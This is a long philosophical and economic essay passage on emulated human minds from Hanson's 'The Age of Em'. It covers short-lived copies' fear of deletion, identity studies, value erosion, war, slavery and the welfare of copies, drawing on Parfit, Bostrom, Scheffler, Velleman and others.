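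The researchers then gave 1,585 people a questionnaire about what would frighten them about dying a year from now. Four items concerned the destruction of the self. The monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7 on these items, and the other groups' averages ranged from 3.04 to 3.63. The researchers also asked thirty Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer, and their responses averaged 2.23. The monastics' overall fear of death was about the same as that of most other groups, so they differed specifically in the fear that their doctrine should have weakened. They believed in an afterlife at least as much as the other religious groups did, so a lack of that belief can't explain the result.

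In another task, people imagined they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same disease, for whom it might work better. About 72% of the monastics kept the medicine even if it would have given the stranger more than five extra years. Between 26% and 34% of the Hindus and Americans did the same.

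Nichols and colleagues suggest that vivid memories of past experiences and the ability to imagine future ones give even a convinced Buddhist a strong sense of having been the same person all along. The doctrine might weaken belief in a self that continues from one life to the next without weakening this everyday sense. Death would then threaten the only self the monastics still felt they had. An em would have the same problem. Ana's copy would remember its childhood as vividly as she does, and ems would need both memory and imagination to work, since a lawyer who couldn't remember her training or imagine her client's reaction would be of little use.

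The study gives reason not to assume that a belief about survival would make a copy calm. Mandik explains how a belief could spread if it led ems to make more copies. But if ems resembled the monastics, they might sincerely say that deletion was only forgetting and agree to make spurs, yet still be terrified a minute before deletion.

The study is weaker evidence about what selection could achieve. Nobody chose these monastics for being unafraid. They had learned the doctrine, and people who were troubled by annihilation may have been more likely to join a monastery in the first place. Lay Tibetans also tended to deny a core self, yet they had the lowest average fear of its destruction. The study covered a single Buddhist tradition, and none of the participants were long-term meditators, though Buddhist philosophers think long practice is necessary to remove the instinctive sense of self.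 An investor would also care about exceptional people rather than averages, since one capable lawyer in ten thousand who was truly calm could become the ancestor of a clan. The questionnaire also concerned an ordinary death, with no near-duplicate to carry on.

### How people judge duplicates

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether people can accept one person being in two places at once, which many philosophers assume nobody can. They ran six online experiments, each with 100 to 154 US residents. In one story, a man called Derek steps into a teletransporter on Earth. Figures then step out on Venus, where his wife hugs one, and on Mars, where his mother hugs the other. About 70% of participants said that Derek hugged both women, but only 56% ticked both planets when asked where he was.

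Weaver and Turri got similar results when they changed the story. When surgeons put the halves of Derek's brain into two bodies, 73% said he hugged both women. In another version, one Derek fetched a shirt from Venus and the other trousers from Mars, after waiting for a second, an hour or a week. About 80% said Derek fetched both, however long the wait. The answers were much the same when one Derek gained five pounds during the week and the other lost five.

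These people would probably find it natural to describe a spur as part of its original, as Hanson does. An hour apart wouldn't trouble them, since a week didn't. But they were judging a stranger in a story that took about three minutes, and nobody in it deleted either Derek. Someone can agree that Derek is in two places and still think it would be terrible to kill him in one of them.

In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) told 1,525 people about accidents that split a person in two, and asked them to divide compensation or settle an inheritance. Most relied mainly on which of the two had kept the person's memories and personality, and many identified both with the original. Nozick, whose theory guided the study, thought we should care disproportionately about our closest successor, and about the others in proportion to how close they are to us. If ems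 did that, they would have reason to provide for their spurs, because an hour-old copy is extremely close to the original. But how people divide money between two successors doesn't show whether they would accept the loss of one because the other remained.

In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) doubt that people really think of one person as two. Identity is transitive, so if Derek is both the man on Venus and the man on Mars, those two must be the same man. Five experiments tested whether people follow this rule. When participants imagined being duplicated, they identified more with the copy if the original died, and those who had switched to the copy tended to switch back if the original was revived. When both successors had an equal claim, fewer people answered "both" once they saw the practical consequences, such as both sharing a bedroom with the original's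 spouse. Participants also said they couldn't imagine two points of view at once.

This suggests that Ana could make spurs fairly easily, because people tend to identify with whoever remains. The spur's reaction is harder to predict. Ana's survival should make it identify with her. But De Freitas and Rips also found that people identified more with a copy when they imagined seeing the world through its eyes, and the spur would see the world through its own eyes for its entire hour. If its own point of view mattered more to it than Ana's survival, it would think of itself as the one about to end.

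Answers to such stories may also be unreliable. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, many philosophers now distrust them because people's judgements seem inconsistent, perhaps due to cognitive biases. Inconsistency would be a more serious problem for a theory of identity than for a prediction about ems. If the wording of a story can change whether people identify with a copy, a clan could choose wording that encourages its members to do so. It could then run many copies, see which ones stayed calm, and make its next spurs from the snapshots those copies came from.

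### Who would volunteer?

Selection would begin with whoever agreed to a scan, and these people might fear death more than most. In *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, participants read about a scientist who uploads himself and loses his body. They didn't see this as dying or as suicide. To the researchers' surprise, people who were more anxious about death approved of the technology more, and so did people who condemned suicide more strongly. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a survey of 1,007 people, found the least approval among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt that their own lives mattered.

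Personality might matter as well. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) reports on research by Michael Laakasuo, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki, which found that manipulative people who believe that the end justifies the means were more likely to approve of uploading. A clan copied from such a person might readily agree to make spurs, but its spurs might be less likely to keep the agreement. Investors would have reason to test for this before lending.

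People who approve of uploading may not volunteer for a scan, and Hanson expects investors to choose candidates who are productive and will repay their loans. But the same person could easily fear death and be enthusiastic about copying. Mandik's Mary makes backups because she wants to survive, and her descendants inherit both that wish and her belief that copying lets her survive. If ems like her came to dominate the economy, selection would have spread the habit of copying without removing the fear. Such an em might gladly make a spur at 8:59 because she was sure that she would continue, and the spur would start its hour as determined to stay alive as she was.

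## Would losing the fear be an erosion of human values?

If competition filled the economy with ems who could end a spur without dread, a feeling almost every human has would become rare. This would be an erosion of human values if competition removed the trait, the trait was valuable, and the people who had it would reject the loss after careful thought. A workforce that lost its phobia of spiders because employers hired the unafraid would meet only the first condition, while one that lost its sense of humour because solemn workers were cheaper would meet all three.

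Whether the last condition is met may depend on whom we ask. Suppose that 1,000 people volunteer for scanning, that ten of them are calm about ending spurs, and that investors copy only those ten. Every em in the resulting economy approves of its own calm, and none of them lost the fear, because the people they were copied from never had it. The other 990 volunteers may still think that something precious has disappeared. Asking only the ems would let the winners of the competition judge its result, so we have to ask all 1,000 volunteers.

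Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests how an upload could build this kind of reflection into a plan to change itself. Before training herself to be calm, Ana could make a copy and give it the power to undo the training within a set time if it thought she had become someone she wouldn't have wanted to be. This would protect her against a change in her own mind, but it wouldn't help if calm clans outgrew anxious ones, because no mind would have changed and the copy would have nothing to undo.

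### The case that it would be a loss

Bostrom argues against the assumption that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will keep producing better things. He thinks the record so far is weak evidence for this, because planets where evolution went badly would have nobody to notice. He describes two ways a society of uploads could grow richer and more complex while losing everything that makes it worthwhile.

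In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, uploads hire outside modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually to manage their personal lives. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The economy ends up enormously wealthy, with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the other scenario, workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because love, games, art and friendship no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he thinks we have no good reason to be confident that they won't happen. He also points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals, and nobody would call that a good result.

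This shows that competition could remove valuable traits, but not that the fear of death is one of them. Bostrom doesn't include it in his list of good things.

Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) suggests why the fear might be valuable. Some desires, such as wanting a comfortable old age, matter only if we are going to be alive. Others, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give us a reason to stay alive. Williams calls these categorical desires. Death frustrates them, so fearing it can be part of caring about a project or a person. Williams also discusses a character in a play who has been 42 years old for three centuries. Bored by everything and with nothing left to want, she refuses another dose of the elixir that keeps her alive. Speaks (2006) explains in *Is immortality desirable?* that Williams thought it rational to avoid death for a while but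 considered an endless life unlivable.

An em that was calm for the same reason as this woman would have lost something important. But Ana's copy might be calm because Ana will finish the book. We could tell the difference by asking the copy how it would feel if Ana were about to be deleted too. If it was horrified, it would still have its categorical desires.

The philosopher Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives another reason to worry about complete calm. He thinks that valuing something involves believing it is valuable, having emotions about it, feeling that those emotions are deserved, and seeing reasons to act for its sake. He adds that valuing something is very closely connected to wanting it to last. On this account, an em that said its life was precious but felt nothing about losing it would hardly value its life at all.

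Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who reviewed *The Age of Em* at Slate Star Codex, objects to approving of future values in advance. Some people reason that because their ancestors were wrong to condemn modern life, they themselves would be wrong to condemn whatever comes next. Alexander thinks they can say this because they imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story about a future society that had legalised rape, and says readers were furious with the author for even imagining it.

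Alexander admits that it is hard to argue on utilitarian grounds against a world of ems who love working 18 hours a day. He calls his own values "provincial" and "arbitrary" but would defend them anyway. Our test is whether people who have a trait would accept losing it, so his refusal to accept such losses is relevant even though it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his values.

He also fears that employers would alter minds directly, perhaps by keeping workers on the equivalent of a targeted stimulant or by controlling the switches to their reward centres. He is writing about leisure and wandering thoughts, but an employer who could do this could presumably also remove the fear of deletion. We could then learn nothing from the worker's later approval, because the employer could have produced that too.

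### The case that it would not

Hanson thinks people's attitudes change less through moral progress than they suppose, and more through adapting to new conditions. Turning foragers into farmers took strong cultural pressure, and people have drifted back towards forager attitudes as they have grown richer. Ems would be poor again, so he expects them to resemble farmers in valuing honour, order, religion and work. Few people descended from farmers would call farming an erosion of human values, though a forager might have. Hanson expects most ems to think it is good to be an em.

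That approval would come from the descendants of the ten calm volunteers, so it can't settle the matter. Alexander makes a similar point with *Brave New World*, where the citizens are content because somebody designed them to be. In a passage Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson concedes that readers who reject the em future may be right that this keeps them true to their core values. He asks them to consider the ems' point of view first, as parents should try to consider a child's before disowning the child. This is reasonable advice, but readers can follow it and still object.

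Hanson gives a better reply in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. Human traits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks competition is more likely to adapt them to new uses than to discard them. Workers who take breaks produce more, a wandering mind can notice a hidden problem, and love and sex help to maintain useful relationships. He still thinks it reasonable to worry about what will be lost, but he expects weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting rather than the complete loss of any major human capacity. A commenter answers that an em needs only a small advantage, such as using 10% less processing power, for its copies to take over an industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to keep altering minds. Who is right depends largely on how much anyone can remove from a brain that nobody understands well.

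If Hanson is right, some fear of death would probably survive. An em that has spent years learning a job is expensive to lose, so its clan benefits if it is careful. An hour-old spur has learned almost nothing that the clan needs to protect. Competition might therefore leave ems afraid of deletion when it would end a career, but not when it would erase only an hour.

Bryan Caplan and Hanson judged these futures very differently in a 2016 exchange on Econlib. On a scale from 0 to 10, Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without AI until they die out naturally, a 5 to one that reaches the em stage and so has a decent chance of lasting longer, and a 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year after that stage is reached. Caplan was appalled and said that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened. Hanson answered that losing 0.1 is a huge harm if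 the whole future is worth enough. He also stressed that he wrote the book as an expert on facts, not values. For someone who values a future mainly for how much life it contains, a change in how ems feel about deletion will barely affect the score, but someone who mainly values what people love now will score the same futures very differently.

Parfit gives more direct support, because he had the ordinary attitude and was glad to lose part of it. In *Reasons and Persons*, he writes that his life seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end when he believed in a deep fact about his identity. Once he gave up that belief, the walls disappeared, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's lives. The Roman poet Lucretius, whom Speaks quotes, agreed with Epicurus that the fear was a mistake. Buddhist teachers also hope to remove it, although the Tibetan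 monastics mentioned earlier were still afraid.

These examples show that at least some people would, on reflection, endorse losing the fear. But Parfit changed his mind because he found an argument persuasive, and he came to care more about others. Competition would favour an em that readily ended spurs even if no argument had persuaded it and it cared about nobody.

### Depending on those who come after

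Scheffler argues that people already depend heavily on others living on after them. He calls this survival of others "the afterlife", although he doesn't believe in life after death. He asks us to imagine learning that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Few of us would be indifferent, even though we wouldn't be there to see it. Many projects would also seem pointless. Cancer research, for instance, may succeed only in the distant future, and a cure is valuable mainly because it would help many people over a long time.

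Part of our horror would be for the people we love, who would die early. To exclude this, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Everyone alive can still live a full life, but people sink into apathy and despair. Scheffler finds something like this plausible. We don't treat it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die, but it would be a catastrophe if nobody came after us. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of people we don't know matters more to us than our own survival.

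If he is right, an em that could face its end because others would carry on would have an attitude that isn't wholly alien to humans. Ana's copy is an extreme example, since Ana and her client will use its report only after it is deleted. If the copy cared about nothing beyond its own experience, it would have little reason to read the contract carefully.

Scheffler doesn't think depending on others removes the fear of death, and he notes that many people are terrified of dying. People who care about posterity may do so partly because they had to come to terms with their own deaths. If so, ems that stopped minding their deaths might also care less about what happens after them. Their concern might also be narrower than the kind Scheffler describes, because his future people are strangers, while Ana is almost the same person as the copy.

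Scheffler considers whether the characters in the novel despair only because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. He doubts it, but he agrees that people who thought they were immortal would be badly shaken to discover in middle age that they weren't. A spur is in a similar position. It remembers always waking up the next day, and then learns that this time it won't. Some of its distress might come from the surprise, so an em who had always known that some of its successors would be spurs might feel less distress.

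### Does it matter where the attitude came from?

Selection would spread calm about deletion among ems even if deletion harmed them. If that makes their calm suspect, the human fear of death is suspect too, because by Parfit's argument evolution would have given us that fear whether or not it was justified. How common either attitude is would therefore not be good evidence about how a copy should feel.

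The two origins differ slightly. The human fear helped keep alive the person who felt it, and people need to be alive to do most of what they value. The ems' calm would spread because it saved their clans money, and it could spread even if it was bad for the copies. This gives some reason to trust the human fear more, but only in the conditions in which it evolved.

Bostrom points out that human dispositions no longer fit our surroundings. If people wanted above all to have as many offspring as possible, men would be eager to donate sperm. The fear of death might fit spurs equally badly. Our ancestors existed only as single copies, so they never had to distinguish between losing one copy and losing them all. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) attributes a related argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn about the dangers of AI. They argue that knowing how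 selection or training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in different conditions. This is a reason for caution about ems too, since they would have human feelings in a world that no human has lived in.

An attitude's origin also doesn't settle whether it is worth keeping. Evolution gave people love for their children, and hardly anyone thinks less of that love after learning why they have it. The argument from origins weakens the claim that the fear is correct, but it doesn't defeat Alexander's position, because he already accepts that his values are arbitrary.

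Origins aside, wanting to live is different from being terrified of dying, as discussed earlier. Most people would probably accept the change on reflection if ems lost the terror but still wanted to live. Losing that desire as well would look much more like an erosion of human values.

### Losing one copy and losing the clan

An em can be calm about ending a spur and still be terrified of losing its whole clan. Hanson writes that ems needn't fear death but would still fear the destruction that war brings. A war could destroy every copy of a lawyer, every stored snapshot of her, and the firms and friends she cares about, leaving nobody to finish her book. An em that dreaded this would still have the attachments that Williams describes.

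Some copies live for years, far longer than an hour-old spur. In large labour markets, Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, whose members socialise mostly with each other and end or retire together. Suppose such a team works together for ten years, and its employer then deletes everyone without keeping snapshots. Other copies of the same people may be working elsewhere, but none of them will remember these friendships. If ems were as calm about this as about losing an hour, they would have lost something that most humans value deeply and would want to keep.

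The economic pressure is weakest in these cases, because a team that works for ten years needs sleep and days off, and deleting it at the end saves only the small cost of retirement. Competition could still make ems calm about such deletions if it was hard to limit that calm to spurs. Training Ana not to mind losing an hour might also stop her from minding the loss of a decade.

### War between ems who accept heavy losses

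The fear of death also protects people other than the one who feels it, because it makes citizens and soldiers reluctant to start wars. The superorganism in Shulman's earlier example lacks this restraint. If a retaliatory strike killed 90% of its inhabitants, it could soon replace them, so it regards their loss as no worse than everyday deletion.

A population that has lost 90% of its members needs about 3.3 doublings to recover, which would take around ten weeks if it doubled every three weeks. Recovery would probably take longer, because the retaliation would also destroy factories and power supplies. A third power could attack during the recovery, so even a fearless superorganism would have a reason not to strike first if it had more than one serious rival.

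The comparison with everyday deletion also depends on who survives. When Ana's spur ends, the clan loses an hour of one lawyer's experience, but a war could destroy whole clans. If the retaliation had a 90% chance of destroying each city, independently of the others, a clan with copies in three cities would have a 73% chance of losing them all, while a clan with copies in 50 cities would have about a 0.5% chance. Hanson expects most ems to live in a few big city-states, which means many clans could face the higher risk unless they stored snapshots somewhere safe. A clan that feared its own extinction would oppose the war even if none of its members feared for themselves.

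Hanson also thinks that poverty would make ems more likely to go to war and that their age would make them less likely. He expects big cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. The further the loss of fear goes, the more dangerous it would be. Ems who calmly accepted only the end of a spur would have almost as much reason as we do to avoid a nuclear war. Ems who would sacrifice whole careers for their clan's aims would have less reason to avoid one, and their rulers could lead them into it more easily.

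### Police and armies from one snapshot

Rulers would also find it easier to control their own citizens. Shulman thinks a superorganism could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of identical copies like the guards described earlier.

Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, at least one will almost certainly refuse, about ten probably will, and others may follow. If all 1,000 are fresh copies from one snapshot and are in the same situation, they will nearly always make the same choice, so there is about a 99% chance that nobody refuses and a 1% chance that everybody does. The ruler could also test the snapshot beforehand and discard it if it refused.

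Hanson likewise thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems. A ruler could run faster than everyone else and give spurs the jobs that require the most trust. But citizens could insist on supplying some of the police, so that officers from several clans would watch each other.

Shulman proposes something similar for the arms inspectors mentioned earlier, whose operators would regularly return them to an earlier snapshot. Each power in a coalition would contribute copies to joint teams. The copies would work inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and each member could warn the outside world separately. Their messages would be short and public, to make it difficult to hide secret codes in them. Inspectors who refused to lose their recent memories would make the scheme much harder to run.

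Enough of these agreements could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. He thinks only a singleton could reliably prevent competition from removing what people value. It could tax the most ruthless ways of working and subsidise ems who kept their humour, friendships and leisure. A single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals. The willingness to be deleted could therefore help protect other human values, even if its spread was a loss.

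Shulman sees a danger here too, because a singleton with bad values might be permanent. If competition changed most ems' values before they formed a singleton, the singleton might protect the changed values instead of the original ones. Shulman therefore suggests choosing and training the earliest ems with great care, while humans still have some influence over what they will be like.

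## How good or bad are short lives for the copies who live them?

Nearly all of a copy's separate life comes before its last minute, so how good that life is depends largely on what the hour is like, whatever the copy feels about its end. Hanson writes that ems will be poor but needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he adds that ems could have excellent entertainment in their leisure time and a comfortable retirement, and that poverty hurts less when nearly everybody is poor.

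A copy that works for an hour and then ends starts rested and free of pain, but it has no leisure time for entertainment and no retirement, though it may remember plenty of both from the original's life. It spends its hour doing comfortable work, and how good that hour is depends largely on whether it likes the work and how its employer treats it.

### Threats and pain at work

Bryan Caplan objects that employers could threaten ems with the things on Hanson's list. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour. He thinks ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, who don't work out of fear of torture. On Econlib, Caplan repeats that workers who can quit are a poor guide to workers who can't. He accepts that forced labour in Soviet and Nazi camps was unproductive, but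 thinks this was because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

The two economists also disagree about how much an employer could know about what workers can do. If a slave owner threatens to execute everyone who produces less than the top tenth, he has to kill 90% of his workers. An owner who can't tell how much each worker can do therefore has to be lenient. Copying could remove this uncertainty. Caplan (2016) suggests that an employer could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieve. The employer could then demand the same from every other copy and threaten them with horrible pain.

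Hanson responds in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias, with the example of a galley. A boss who can watch each rower can whip anyone who slackens. If he sees only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew, and if he sees only when it arrives, he will often punish them for bad weather. Even savage incentives work less well when it is harder to trace a result to a worker. Caplan's test would reveal an em's general ability, but complex work depends on details that only the worker sees at the time. Pain also makes it harder to think, and resentful workers find hidden ways to do damage. Hanson says that slaves in skilled trades and households were beaten less than field slaves for reasons like these.

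This argument works well for managers but less well for spurs. An employer could give the same contract to twenty copies of Ana from one snapshot and compare the mistakes each one caught. Caplan's method is most likely to work when tasks are short and standard and the workers are identical. But a commenter on Hanson's post asks why anyone would bother torturing ems when they could copy whichever ones did best without it. Punishing a copy also uses hardware time, and copies made later from the same snapshot won't remember it. An employer could get around this by frightening Ana thoroughly once before taking the snapshot, so that every copy started its hour afraid.

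Hanson's review of the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery* (Overcoming Bias) concluded that controlling every action through threats can be profitable in work like mining or picking cotton, but is inefficient for most complex jobs. Low wages would also leave slave owners with little to gain. If free ems earned 5% more than their running costs, owning one would save at most that 5%, and guarding it would reduce the saving.

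The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. Robin Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South, but the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. The figure matters because Hanson relies partly on the rarity of slavery in the past to argue that most ems wouldn't be slaves.

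Even if slavery were rare, it could involve a great many ems. Hanson concedes that full control would probably be efficient for some jobs, and that copies of a single enslaved em could fill an entire slave sector. If 1% of a trillion ems were enslaved, that would be 10 billion ems, more than the number of humans alive today.

Caplan isn't troubled by his prediction, because he doubts that ems would be conscious and so thinks they would feel no pain. Anyone who accepts his view of employers but thinks ems would be conscious has reason to find the prediction horrifying.

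### A copy that nobody tells the truth

An employer can also wrong a worker without causing pain. *Lena* by qntm (2021) is a short story written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that anyone managed to run, that of Miguel Acevedo, a young neurologist who volunteered in 2031. Decades later, operators worldwide use copies of him for driving, warehouse work and many other jobs. Each copy wakes up cheerful and expects to take part in an experiment.

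Operators have found that copies cooperate best if they believe it is 2033, when emulation research was still new and exciting. Operators also tell them that the biological Acevedo is enjoying his retirement, because copies who learn he has died become withdrawn. Under heavy workloads, copies develop serious mental illnesses within a year or two. The biological Acevedo came to think the upload was the greatest mistake of his life and wanted every copy deleted.

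Suppose one of these copies runs for an hour on an interesting task and ends before it suspects anything. If all that matters is how the hour feels, the hour is good, and the lie makes it better. But Acevedo wanted to contribute to research and to know what had become of the world. The copy gets neither, so if what matters is getting what Acevedo wanted, the hour goes badly even though the copy never finds out.

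A reader in an online discussion of the story calls it a parable about slavery and labour rights, and asks why the operators persuade each new copy when they could persuade one and save it in its cooperative state. That would take less work, but the copies would be just as misinformed.

Ana's copy is better off because it starts from that morning's snapshot and knows why it exists. But if her clan were still using this snapshot twenty years later because it did excellent work, new copies would wake up with outdated beliefs about their families and clients. Someone would have to decide what to tell them, and the truth might lower their output.

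### One copy for sixteen hours, or sixteen copies for one

Suppose Ana has 16 contracts to review. She could make one copy that works for 16 hours, or 16 copies that each work for one hour. Ana continues to exist in either case, and her system deletes each copy when it has finished. Both plans involve 16 hours of conscious work, but the second ends 16 minds instead of one.

Hedonists think that a life is good to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. For them, the plans are equally good if all the hours feel the same. They probably wouldn't, because the single copy would get tired. Suppose that the first hour is worth one unit of pleasure and that each later hour is worth 0.04 units less than the one before. The single copy then gets

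1 + 0.96 + 0.92 + … + 0.40 = 11.2 units,

while the 16 fresh copies get 16 between them. Dread could reverse this result, because the second plan has 16 endings to dread instead of one. If each copy's dread cancels more than 0.32 units, or about 19 minutes of pleasant work, the single copy is the better choice.

If a life goes well when people get what they want, we need to know what the copies want. All of them want the clients to get good advice, and Ana can see to that. If each copy also wants to see its daughter that evening, the first plan frustrates one such desire and the second frustrates 16. But if each copy only wants the daughter to have her mother at home, Ana fulfils all 16 wishes by going home. An employer could also train the copies to want only a finished review, and then neither plan would frustrate anybody.

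On the deprivation account, a copy in the earlier example lost 5.5 units by missing ten years of retirement. If every copy could have had that retirement, the total loss from deletion is 5.5 units under the first plan and 88 under the second. At the same rate of one unit a year, the 16 hours of work are worth about 0.002 units.

The 88 units measure how much worse the short lives are than longer ones, so they don't show that the short lives were worse than nothing. Subtracting 88 from 0.002 and concluding that the copies had terrible lives would be a mistake. By that method, almost any human life would be terrible if medicine could have extended it by a century. The 88 units do show that, if retirement is possible, whether the copies get it matters far more than how Ana divides up the contracts.

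Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that we can't work out the value of a life by adding up its moments. He compares a life that starts in misery and ends in peace with one that goes the other way. Even if the two contain the same amount of well-being, most people would think the improving life was better. Velleman thinks this is because later events change what earlier ones meant, not because later years count for more. If ten bad years of marriage lead to a happy one, the couple may see those years as the foundation of their happiness. If they divorce and are just as happy with other people, they may see the same years as wasted.

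This seems to favour the single copy. It can struggle with the first contract, learn from its mistakes and handle the last one easily. Sixteen separate copies might all struggle, and none would benefit from what it had learned.

But what happens after 10:00 can also affect what a copy's hour was worth. Suppose a client avoids ruin because of a clause the copy found. The copy's effort was worthwhile, but it would have been wasted if the client had abandoned the deal at 9:30 without telling anyone. The hour would have felt the same in both cases. Velleman thinks later events can't change how well someone was doing at the time, but can change what that time contributed to their life as a whole. He is writing about ordinary lives, so it is unclear whether Ana's success can complete her copy's story.

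How good or bad the copy's life is also depends on when it began. If the copy is a new person, its whole life consists of starting and finishing one task. If its life includes Ana's first 50 years, as Lewis's theory implies, a long life ends in the middle of its projects because of a contract. Velleman compares deciding when to die with deciding how to end a story, and thinks that someone may reasonably turn down a few more good weeks. Fifteen more hours of contracts would hardly improve the way a 50-year life ends.

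### Do similar hours count separately?

These comparisons assume that 16 copies have 16 separate experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers the hardest case, in which two brains are in exactly the same state. He uses "Duplication" for the view that there are two experiences and "Unification" for the view that there is only one.

Bostrom supports Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so a hedonist would have no objection to it. The implications are even stranger if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, because every possible human brain state would then almost certainly exist somewhere already and nothing we did could create new pain. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification as part of an argument that there is only one person in all conscious life.

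Ana's copies differ from each other as soon as they start reading different contracts, so nearly all of their experience would count separately even if Unification is true. The fact that one copy had a very similar hour doesn't make deleting another harmless. The choice between Unification and Duplication would matter if an employer ran the same copy on two machines with identical inputs to catch hardware errors. If Duplication is true, there would then be two pleasant or miserable hours instead of one.

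It isn't obvious when a second experience begins. Bostrom imagines slicing a running computer in half lengthwise by putting a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component and then moving the halves apart. He argues that the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond independently to different inputs. If the insulation is imperfect or covers only some parts, it is harder to say how much experience there is, and Bostrom concludes that in some such cases the number of identical experiences isn't a whole number. A clan that wanted to know how much its copies suffered might therefore have to examine its hardware as well as count the copies.

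Some people care less about the number of good experiences than about the share of all experiences that are good. *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, an online essay, takes this view of its writer's own future selves. The writer wants as high a proportion of them as possible to be happy, and has no interest in having more of them. By that standard, 16 happy copies are no better than one. But if one of Ana's two copies was in agony, making another 998 happy copies would reduce the share in agony from a half to 0.1% without making the agony any less bad.

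### A thousand people at one breakfast

Counting people instead of experiences leads to a different problem. On Lewis's theory, 1,001 people are present at Ana's breakfast if she will later be copied a thousand times. Philosophers call this the multiple occupancy view. Briggs and Nolan (2015) argue in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* that the view has strange ethical consequences when combined with the aim of producing the best total result and a plausible rule for adding up benefits.

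Suppose Ana and a stranger both have a headache at breakfast, and there is one painkiller. If we add up the benefit to every person, giving it to Ana helps 1,001 people, her and her copies, while giving it to the stranger helps one. Her clan could strengthen her claim just by scheduling more copies. This makes Ana a new kind of utility monster. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* explains Robert Nozick's original example, in which the monster gets so much more well-being out of resources than anyone else that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everybody to it.

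Chappell replies to Nozick by imagining a monster that starts out suffering massively, which makes helping it first seem much less absurd. This reply doesn't help in Ana's case, because her headache hurts no more than the stranger's. A simpler solution is to count her headache once because she feels it once, however many people will later remember it. This is harder to accept for anyone who thinks that experiences matter only because people have them. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan rejects Jacob Ross's related claim that cases of fission can't be reconciled with everyday ethical thinking.

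After 9:00, there really are many copies. If a thousand of them have headaches, there are a thousand headaches, and together those copies have a far stronger claim than one stranger. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think mass-produced digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources because together they could benefit so much.

### Does a new copy make up for a deleted one?

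At 10:00, Ana's system could give the copy another contract, or delete it and start a fresh copy from the 9:00 snapshot. Either way, one mind would work for the next hour. If only total well-being matters, the fresh copy fully makes up for the loss of the old one, and might even be slightly preferable because it isn't tired.

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer discussed this idea, known as replaceability, in connection with killing farm animals. Velleman offers a reason why cows might be replaceable. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care whether it has more good moments or fewer. He concludes that death can't harm it. But the copy can think about its future and care how its life goes, so this argument doesn't show that the copy is replaceable.

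One objection to the replacement is that it is bad for a copy that already exists. *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley, 2024) examines theories on which people's welfare matters more or less depending on when they exist, or on whether they exist regardless of what we do. They typically imply that we never have to create extra people. On these theories, the existing copy's loss would count at 10:00, but the benefit to a new copy might not, so Ana should let the existing copy continue. But at 8:59 no copies existed, and the theories didn't seem to rule out a plan to use 16 of them in turn. Ana could therefore adopt the plan without doing anything wrong and be obliged to abandon it an hour later.

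Thornley points out that whether someone counts as an extra person can depend on our view of personal identity. If Ana survives as her copy, a pleasant hour for the copy benefits someone who already exists, but if the copy is a new person, the same hour may give Ana no reason to create it. Thornley uses cases of fission to argue that theories that treat these cases differently either face the same problems as their rivals or turn out not to be especially concerned with particular people.

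Critics of Hanson worry about replacement on a much larger scale, where employers delete vast numbers of uploads who love life whenever the hardware could run something better. In an online exchange with one critic, Hanson answered that almost any competitive world contains a lot of death on a large enough scale, but that this doesn't mean individuals will often feel terrified. He said that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway sounded good to him. The critic preferred better lives to more lives, and said he would accept a future without himself or anyone like him to avoid one with so much death and so little choice.

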